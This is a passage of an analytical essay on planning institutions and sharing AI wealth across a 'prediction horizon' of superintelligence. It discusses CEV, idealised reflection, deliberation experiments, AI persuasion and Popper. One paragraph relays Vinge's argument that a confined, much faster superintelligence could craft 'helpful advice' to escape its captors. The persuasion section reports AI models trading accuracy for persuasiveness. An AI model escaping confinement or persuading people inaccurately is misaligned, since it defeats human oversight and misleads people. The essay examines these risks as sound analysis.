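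They admit that the proportional theory can seem fanatical. It ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might score very low on this scale and still be wonderful. A planner who would be content with common-sense utopia therefore needs much less from deliberation than one who wants 90% of the best feasible future.

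### Whether people would converge

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In the companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would aim at the best futures in the same way. Most people with power would have to converge on the correct moral view and want to act on it. The essay calls this WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational. These people would have to be motivated by a wish to do whatever is best. Someone who loves helping the poor, and would continue even if she learned that something else mattered more, lacks this motivation.

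People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason to hope that deliberation would reach good answers. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everybody has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more.

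Past moral progress gives some hope too, but much of it happened because victims of injustice campaigned for change. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. We should also expect to approve of whatever values history has given us, so our approval is weak evidence that they are better than earlier ones.

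Superintelligent advisers could correct the mistakes of fact and logic that may cause much of today's moral disagreement, but they would not necessarily change what people want. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and many people might use AI in the same way. Wealth could help if people met their own needs and spent the rest on others, but so far it has not had that effect among the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

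The essay's main argument against WAM-convergence is a dilemma. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the truth might strike most people as alien. People could learn it and ignore it, as many already do with their beliefs about giving to charity, or avoid learning it because they expect it to make demands on them. If realism is false, nothing outside people's own attitudes would lead them to the same answer. To converge, even two people who want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number that no human has had.

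The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. A truth that seems alien today might seem obvious after a century of argument, as the equality of the sexes now does to many people whose great-grandparents would have dismissed it. MacAskill himself is uncertain. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and the Forethought essay gives 5–10%. These are personal judgements, and a tenfold revision in three years shows that the evidence does little to constrain them.

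### Bargaining without agreement

MacAskill places most of his remaining hope in trade. In the scenario he and Moorhouse consider most promising, at least one person in a million, weighted by power, converges on the right view and bargains with the rest. If there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, a small share of the universe might satisfy this minority almost completely. If value grows in proportion to resources, the minority will compete with everyone else who always wants more, including people who want galaxies as trophies.

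The terms of the bargain depend on when people make it. Before they are rich, many might leave distant galaxies to others in return for a comfortable life, but once they have everything money can buy on Earth, they may want the galaxies as well. The voting rule matters too, because a majority could ban something it cares little about even if a minority values it above everything else.

The extortion that worries MacAskill would do the most harm according to moral theories that weigh bad things much more heavily than good ones, because carrying out a few threats could then destroy most of the value that trade creates. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires significant sacrifices, and should give a small share of resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy. The second proposal would provide insurance using few resources,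 since one galaxy in a thousand might be enough to give several groups nearly everything they want.

### Asking an AI what people would want

People could ask an AI to work out what they would agree on, instead of bargaining. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, after he stopped believing that a superintelligence would find out for itself what was good. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, and a helper who knows this would see that Fred, in an important sense, wants box B.

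Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea from one fact about a box to everything that humanity believes and values. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. For each predicted wish it would estimate three quantities:

- Spread: how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle: how far it contradicts the person's other wishes.
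- Distance: how hard it would be to explain to her as she is today.

The AI would act only where the wishes of many people strongly agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts that the people we would eventually become would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand today. It should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying what there is. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer. Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules before finishing the paper, and came to see weighing agreement as optional.

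He meant CEV only as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wish were for a constitution instead, or for no superintelligence at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. CEV is therefore a process approach that needs a blueprint for only one procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AGI with complicated goals. Nobody has shown how to do that.

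Even a perfectly obedient machine would need a definition of what to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would include all living humans and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He accepted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable worlds, so long as each was a nice place to live. But if one definition leads to a world of religious devotion and another to a world of pleasure, whoever writes the definition chooses between them.

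### No neutral way to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turns this into a general objection in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He considers the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after an ideal process of reflection, and asks how to decide which process is ideal. One option is to give her all the facts. But she could know them all and still not know how far to trust a simple principle over a strong intuition, and the order in which she learns them might affect her conclusions. Another option is to use the process she prefers today, but she may be torn between several, or prefer one that would end her inquiry early. A third is to use the process she would choose after ideal reflection, but finding that out already requires an ideal process. Her approval afterwards is a poor test of a process, because someone who has been brainwashed may approve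 of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist might call it brainwashing, while its readers say it opened their eyes. If there is no moral truth independent of their attitudes, it is hard to say who is right.

Groups have a simpler version of the problem. Suppose an assembly has to choose between funding the AI dividend from company shares, funding it from a land tax, and giving everyone computing capacity instead. Three equal factions rank the options as follows:

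| Faction | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shares | Land tax | Computing |
| 2 | Land tax | Computing | Shares |
| 3 | Computing | Shares | Land tax |

If the assembly votes first between shares and the land tax, and then between the winner and computing, computing wins. If it starts with the land tax and computing, shares win. The chair therefore decides the result by choosing the order, even though every member has reflected as much as she likes and votes sincerely.

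Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, adds that the place where people reflect changes them. A person who spends fifty years in a quiet community of philosophers, with AI tutors and no need to earn a living, will make friends there, come to admire some of them, and end up with values that are partly theirs. He also rejects the argument that anti-realists lose nothing by betting on convergence. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for if she defers to a procedure she barely understands.

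A realist can reply that some procedures are better because they lead to the truth more often. If two methods of adding up a bill give different totals, at least one is wrong, but that doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary. This answers the charge that every procedure is equally good, but it doesn't help anyone choose one, because people can't check an ethical theory the way they can check a bill.

Carlsmith's own reply suits anti-realists better. Different idealised versions of a person might disagree about a great deal and still nearly all reject torture, just as people who can't agree on the best voting system can agree to reject one under which everybody loses. The person can treat these versions of herself as advisers while accepting that the final choice is hers. Planners on either side of the debate therefore have reason to let several groups reflect separately, under different rules,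 and to act irreversibly only where the groups agree. Realists could treat such agreement as some evidence of the truth, and anti-realists would at least know that the outcome did not depend on who had designed the procedure.

### What experiments on deliberation have found

Researchers have tested deliberation on a small scale. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing papers, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report on one in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented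 immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A follow-up about a year later found that the participants also voted differently from the control group.

In 2016 and 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Of the members, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly came close to anticipating what the country would accept, but the votes don't show whether the decision was right. Someone who believes that abortion is a grave wrong would say that the assembly and the voters made the same mistake.

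Small changes in design can reverse the effect. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put about sixty Coloradans into ten groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Most participants' views became more extreme, and the two cities' residents moved further apart. The groups had no balanced briefing and included nobody from the other side.

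AI has since taken over part of the mediator's work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics. One language model drafted statements for the group, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these rankings in a simulated election to choose a statement. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Across studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system used a model from 2022, so current models could probably write better statements.

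Later projects have involved more people but less deliberation. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on about 4,000 ideas for their county's future, and Google's AI tools summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. But the participants were self-selected and could not reply to one another. They were also voting on matters such as traffic and restaurants, on which neighbours can agree without sharing a view of the good life.

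These trials show that ordinary people can understand difficult questions, change their minds and find compromises when someone designs the discussion well. A random sample of 500 estimates the opinions of a whole country to within about four percentage points. Such a sample can't show how a civilisation would deliberate, because a civilisation reflects for much longer, its most powerful members have a great deal to lose, and it has no outside organiser to keep the briefing papers fair. The studies also measure agreement or satisfaction, neither of which shows that a moral conclusion is right. To test more directly whether the procedure determines the answer, researchers could give the same question to twenty assemblies with different organisers and AI mediators. If all twenty reached similar conclusions, Carlsmith's worry would matter less in practice.

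### AI character and persuasion

AI can also argue people out of their views. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to change the minds of 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average after the conversations, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because the AI mostly used accurate evidence.

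However, persuasion and accuracy don't always go together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but when methods like this increased persuasion, they tended to reduce accuracy. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and others reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. A deliberating society therefore can't assume that the side with the better arguments will win if the other side has more persuasive AI.

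An AI system can influence its users' views even if nobody intends it to. Its character, meaning the values and habits that its developers train into it, affects which considerations it mentions first and when it tells a user that she is wrong. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. People tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to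 argue for that side, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

Both experiments measured opinions shortly after a single session, so they don't show what years of advice would do. But even a small effect could matter if many people share an adviser. If 40% of voters ask the same assistant about a referendum and it moves one in twenty of them from No to Yes, 2% of all voters switch sides and the margin changes by four points.

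Shared advice also weakens one of the best arguments for deciding together. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one adviser that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Similarly, if a careful planner has several groups reflect separately, they might agree only because they all consulted the same model.

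Using many different advisers would restore some of that independence, but the Forethought essay points out that advisers with different training and personalities could also drive people's values further apart. An assistant that refused to discuss morality would not be neutral, since it would leave people with whatever views they already had. It would be more useful to require assistants to present the best arguments on several sides, and to let outside researchers test whether they do.

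Moorhouse and MacAskill mention biased training of AI advisers as one way a society might come to hold the convenient belief that digital minds are mere tools. Such training could also bias decisions about the wealth fund. When an elected assembly meets to decide who should own the AI companies, its members may have spent years discussing fairness with assistants that those companies trained.

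## Which approach the prediction horizon supports

A planner today can't foresee what such an assembly will know, what its country will own, or who will be advising its members. She might conclude that she should leave the decisions to the assembly. Her argument would have four steps:

1. Nobody can predict what follows superintelligence.
2. A blueprint works only if such predictions are right.
3. A process does not need them.
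4. Therefore people should plan a process.

How much this argument proves depends on which version of the horizon claim its first step uses. The third step overstates the case for processes under any version.

### Who has argued this way

MacAskill shares the horizon argument's conclusion but reaches it for a different reason. His objection to utopias, in the viatopia essay for Forethought, is about moral mistakes, and it would stand even if he could predict the next thousand years accurately. One reader of the essay came closer to the horizon argument by asking whether a safe superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering such questions. But that reader was also relying on a prediction, that a superintelligence could be safe and would help.

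At the 1998 symposium, Sandberg complained that people used the horizon as a reason to stop thinking. He said many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end arguments by invoking the will of God. Vinge's 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describes events after the singularity as being as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical in such a future. He spent the rest of the talk on futures without superintelligence, where planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

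### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper defended a version of the first step long before Vinge, when he criticized historicism, the belief that history follows laws that reveal where it is going. He argued that what people know strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history either. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

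Popper supports the claim about knowledge by pointing out that nobody can know today what people will learn only tomorrow. Someone who understood in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. Popper didn't consider this a proof, but in 1982 he published one in *The Open Universe*, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If the proof works, even a superintelligence could not write a complete blueprint for a society that included itself.

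The argument still allows some predictions. Popper applied it only to events that new knowledge affects, and he accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. For example, a government can predict that a dividend set as a share of profits will fall when profits fall, whatever anyone invents. People can also foresee a discovery without knowing what it will be. When President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, engineers had not yet decided how to do it.

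Popper's second argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that historical trends, such as a growth in freedom, last only as long as the conditions behind them. Astronomers can predict the planets far ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but no society is like that. Superintelligence would change many conditions at once, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend today's trends past it.

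Popper's argument for piecemeal reform starts with nearly the same step as the horizon argument. According to the reference entry *piecemeal social engineering*, he thought that only small-scale, continually amended reform could be rationally justified. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his remark that a piecemeal engineer may still "cherish some ideals" for society as a whole. So by Popper's standard, a reformer could hope for viatopia as long as she changed one institution at a time.

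Piecemeal reform also relies on a prediction, that the world will change slowly enough for reformers to see the effects of what they have done. If they need four years to evaluate a welfare reform, and superintelligence transforms the economy every six months, eight transformations will have happened before the results arrive, and nobody will be able to tell which changes caused what. Popper made the same objection to utopian engineering. If knowledge grows fast enough, it also applies to the piecemeal reform he favored.

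### What a process has to predict

A process planner has to predict that his assembly will survive the arrival of superintelligence, avoid capture, and lead to a good outcome.

Survival is difficult because machines may think much faster than people. In his 1993 paper, Vinge used this point against Drexler's suggestion that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge argued that a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly than she did could surely, over some years of her own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set her free. At that ratio, a machine would have more than 450 years of its own time to prepare a reply while an assembly debated for four hours. The process planner is therefore predicting that machines will wait for people to decide, despite thinking much faster.

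He could have developers build that restraint into the machines. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competitors would build unrestricted ones. This is too pessimistic as a general claim about competition. Airlines follow strict safety rules without losing their passengers to reckless rivals, but only because governments ground those rivals. A process would need an authority that could stop reckless AI developers in the same way.

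People could capture a deliberative process through the technology it uses. Vinge proposed using computer networks to make teams more effective, but warned that in politics such automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. Popper's objection to blueprints also applies to processes. He argued that no institution can completely govern the people in it, so utopian planners end up trying to mould people to fit the plan. Someone whose process works only with open-minded citizens has the same temptation, and might use schools or AI tutors to produce them.

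Even a process that survives and stays free might not reach good answers, since people who reflect well may never agree. Suppose a process has an 80% chance of surviving, a 70% chance of staying free if it survives, and a 70% chance of reaching good answers if it does both. It would then succeed about 39% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). A blueprint with the same chance of surviving and a 50% chance of being right would succeed 40% of the time. These numbers are made up, but a planner who prefers the process has to believe similar estimates, and each is a forecast about the world after superintelligence. The third step therefore establishes only that a process needs different predictions from a blueprint, which may or may not be easier to make.

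### If nothing done now makes a difference

The argument fails if the total version of its first step, the horizon claim, is true. If P(V|a) = P(V) for every action a, what follows superintelligence has the same expected value whether people choose a constitution, a worldwide framework, an elected assembly or an unrelated law about water pipes. The fourth step is that people should choose one of these over the others, which makes sense only if the total version is false.

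Bostrom objected in 1998 that nobody would have a reason to steer the future if it were impossible to know anything about the world after the singularity. His objection applies only to this version of the prediction horizon, which he distinguished from the claim that we know little about that world. He also regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

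The equation covers only what happens after superintelligence, so plans could still differ in the good they do before it. A government that believed the total version would stop saving for the world after AGI and spend the money on people who need it now. It would behave like a piecemeal reformer, but the horizon would give it no reason to think piecemeal reform is a good way to prepare for superintelligence.

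Philosophers discuss a similar worry under the name of cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive. Everything those children do, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the good deed. Such effects do not die away like ripples on a pond, and they probably don't cancel out. If an act has n later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total has an average size of about

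√(2n/π)

times a single effect. With 10,000 effects, each as large as the benefit of crossing the road, the total would on average be about 80 times that benefit, in one direction or the other. Nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out for the best.

Greaves argues that people should help anyway, because for every way that helping could lead to some distant disaster, there is an equally likely way that not helping could. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable ones. She counts an effect as foreseeable if the act changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect remains very unlikely. By that standard, a treaty that raises the chance of a good future from 1% to 2% has a foreseeable effect.

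The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone will pick a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if the options are "red or not red", but one tenth if they are a list of ten colours. *The Cluelessness Objection* reports Greaves's reply that a restricted version of the principle is clearly right in cases like the old lady's. It would be unreasonable to think that saving a random person is more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years later than to prevent one.

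Planners can't always use this reply. Someone who divides the future into good and bad might give each a probability of one half. But if she splits the bad futures into dictatorship and extinction and treats all three outcomes as equally likely, the good one gets only a third. She therefore can't work out how likely a good future is from the prediction horizon alone.

Greaves sees a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and they don't mirror each other. A ban on settling other star systems gives people time to decide how to divide space, but it also keeps everyone within reach of a single tyrant. A planner can't assume that these reasons cancel out. She might think that an assembly's chance of choosing well is anywhere between 30% and 70%, and a constitution's anywhere between 40% and 60%. The assembly's range extends both higher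 and lower, so she can't rank the two. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. If so, planners of every kind are worse off, and process planners gain no advantage.

### What each version leaves standing

The other versions of the horizon claim leave planners something to work with.

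| Version | Detailed end state | Framework | Process | Piecemeal reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | No effect on what follows | No effect on what follows | No effect on what follows | No effect on what follows, but helps people beforehand |
| Detail | Works where it relies only on predictable outcomes | Works if someone can enforce its few rules | Works if people keep the power to decide | Works while reformers can see results in time |
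| Values | May make a moral mistake permanent | Allows different values, but its own rules express a moral view | Best option if people can learn | Works against harms that nearly everyone recognises |
| Fog | Needs revision as forecasts fail | Lasts better if people can amend most of it | Suits distant choices | Suits near choices, but may miss options that close slowly |

The detail version leaves room for more design than people usually suppose. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose. If the cutter makes two pieces that she values equally, she is sure to get half by her own valuation, whichever piece the chooser takes and however intelligent the chooser is. If a more intelligent machine cut and she chose, it might disguise a bad piece as a good one. A treaty between people and machines could therefore let the people do the cutting, without anyone having to predict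 what there will be to divide. Someone would still have to make the machines keep the treaty.

In 1998 Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If settlers left at half the speed of light, and ships sent to enforce the law followed ten years later at 60% of it, the ships would need another fifty years to catch up. If both travelled at the same speed, the ships would never catch up. Designers who want rules for settling space could therefore conclude that the rules must be in force before the first launch, even if they don't know how the ships will work.

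The cake-cutting rule fails under the values version, because the cutter might later learn that she had valued the wrong things. A process has its clearest advantage under this version, which is also the closest to MacAskill's argument. But this version favours a process only if people can learn what is good and act on it, and the founders still have to use their present values to decide who may vote.

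Some values are safer to act on than others. Popper wanted politics to reduce misery before it tried to increase happiness, partly because people know misery from experience and agree about it more easily than about happiness. A piecemeal reformer can therefore fight famine without first settling questions in moral philosophy. His advice is less useful for digital minds, whose misery people might not recognise.

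Fog favours designs that people can revise, and it suggests how often. Suppose the chance that a rule still suits the world halves every h years. To keep that chance above 80%, people have to review the rule every

h × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32h years.

If h is 10 for a tax on AI companies and 100 for the rule that each adult has one vote, planners should review the tax about every three years and the voting rule about every 32. If superintelligence made everything change ten times as fast, the tax would need a review every four months. Planners who can't tell when that will happen should tie reviews to both dates and events, such as a sudden fall in the share of income from wages.

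### Scenarios instead of one forecast

In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals planning under uncertainty not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He said they should instead work out several credible scenarios, watch for signs of each, and use the opportunities that appear. He admitted that scenarios can't cover every surprise, but hoped they would give people more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

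He gave four scenarios:

- The machines stop: some catastrophe, such as an electromagnetic pulse, destroys the chips on which everything depends.
- Legacy software forever: computers stop improving, and programmers spend their time maintaining old code.
- The singularity, which he thought the likeliest of the futures that were not disasters.
- Ubiquitous law enforcement: cheap computing allows a government to enforce its laws everywhere.

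Recent progress in AI has made the second scenario much less likely than it seemed in 2005, but the others are still possible. Vinge did not extend the method past the horizon. He compared his remarks about software after the singularity to a tadpole's thoughts on managing wetlands. His scenarios help a planner prepare for whether and how superintelligence arrives, and they are equally useful for testing a blueprint or a process.

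In his 2007 talk, Vinge added that scenarios are a poor substitute for experience. Doctors know which habits damage the heart because researchers followed thousands of people in Framingham, Massachusetts. Nobody can study civilisations this way, because we have only one to observe. Vinge wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, first among the asteroids and eventually around other stars, so that they could learn from one another's histories. His plan resembles Nozick's filter, but it conflicts with MacAskill's proposal to delay settling other stars. Settling only the solar system would provide some of the experience while leaving the decision about other stars open.

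### Designing beforehand, or moving the horizon

Two rival conclusions fit the first step of the argument at least as well as "plan a process" does. One is that people should design the important institutions before superintelligence arrives, if nobody can steer events afterward. Planning a process leaves decisions to people beyond the horizon, who might be as lost as we would be. Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer at the 1998 symposium, warned that people who put off thinking about the singularity because it seemed frightening or silly would lose their chance to stay in control. Another participant, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", and still thought people had a duty to create the tools for the future they wanted. He hoped for a free market of cooperating minds with strong safeguards, and wanted researchers to prepare for it by working on contracts and secure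 communication.

This conclusion is strongest if later generations will have little power. Suppose a design adopted today has a 30% chance of lasting and, if it lasts, a 60% chance of being good. Suppose also that a later assembly has only a 10% chance of being able to choose and, if it can, a 90% chance of choosing well. Designing now then has an 18% chance of success, while leaving the choice to the assembly has a 9% chance, even though the assembly is wiser. The comparison changes if people after the horizon can see further than we can because they have better minds or trustworthy advisers. The comparison also assumes that today's designers can affect what follows, so, like the case for a process, it is incompatible with the total version.

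The other rival conclusion is that people should postpone the horizon. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge considers a hard takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives within about a hundred hours and without obvious warning. He compares it to an earthquake and thinks it may be beyond any rational planning. He thinks a soft takeoff lasting years might leave time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. That time would help both blueprint and process planners.

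In 1993 Vinge did not think that anyone could stop superintelligence. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument applies to a ban by one country and is weaker against a treaty that all the leading countries can verify. At the symposium, the novelist David Brin gave a different reason for haste. He thought that as weapons of mass destruction spread to smaller groups, civilisation needs to grow wiser quickly to survive. Anyone who would postpone superintelligence therefore has to weigh the risks of the extra years.

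A simple model shows what each conclusion assumes. Let s be the chance that superintelligence arrives, W the expected value of the future if it does, and N the expected value if it doesn't. The expected value of the whole future is

s × W + (1 − s) × N.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge planned for N, the futures without superintelligence. People who want to design institutions beforehand are trying to raise W. People who want to prevent superintelligence are trying to lower s, and those who only want to delay it hope to use the time to raise W.

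If s is 90%, a plan that raises N by 10 adds 1 to the total, while a plan with a 10% chance of raising W by 20 adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8. So a planner who is nearly convinced that she can't affect the world after superintelligence may still do better by trying. Lowering s helps only if N is greater than W. Someone who couldn't predict anything about the world after superintelligence wouldn't know which was greater, so she would need evidence that superintelligence is dangerous to justify preventing it.

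### Sharing the wealth across the horizon

A government planning how to share wealth from AGI can fix some parts of the scheme now and leave others open. It could promise every citizen an equal part of a fixed share of national output. That promise doesn't depend on whether the profits go to AI companies, landowners or an industry nobody has thought of, but officials must be able to measure output and collect the money. The detail version of the horizon is therefore mostly not a problem for this blueprint. The values version is a reason to let a later assembly decide whether each copy of a citizen should receive a payment. Until then, the government could pay only people who were born rather than copied, and say that the rule is temporary.

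The fog version of the prediction horizon is a reason to review the tax often and the right to a payment rarely. The government should still buy public shares early, since it may not be able to later. It can do all this without knowing what an ideal society looks like, but it has to predict that a tax office and an elected assembly will still have authority over the owners of the most powerful machines.

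Planners can use Vinge's scenarios to find faults they would miss with a single forecast. If the machines stopped, a dividend that existed only in digital accounts would vanish when people needed it most, so the government should keep a register and a way of paying that work without computers. If progress stalled, most people would still have jobs and the fund would earn much less than planners had hoped, so the government shouldn't promise a fixed income. Under ubiquitous law enforcement, officials could silence a critic by stopping her payments. The law should therefore make the payment unconditional and let her challenge any interruption in an independent court, though neither measure would help if the government also controlled the courts.

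If superintelligence did arrive, the dividend could make citizens less careful. In his 2005 talk, Vinge observed that people happily ignore a catastrophic risk they can't measure when the behaviour that causes it keeps bringing larger rewards. He was thinking of society's dependence on microchips, but voters who received more each year from AI companies would be in the same position. Paying the dividend from the whole economy would weaken the temptation to ignore the risk, since no single company's growth would determine how much each voter received. Some temptation would remain, because a pause that slowed the whole economy would still reduce everyone's payment.
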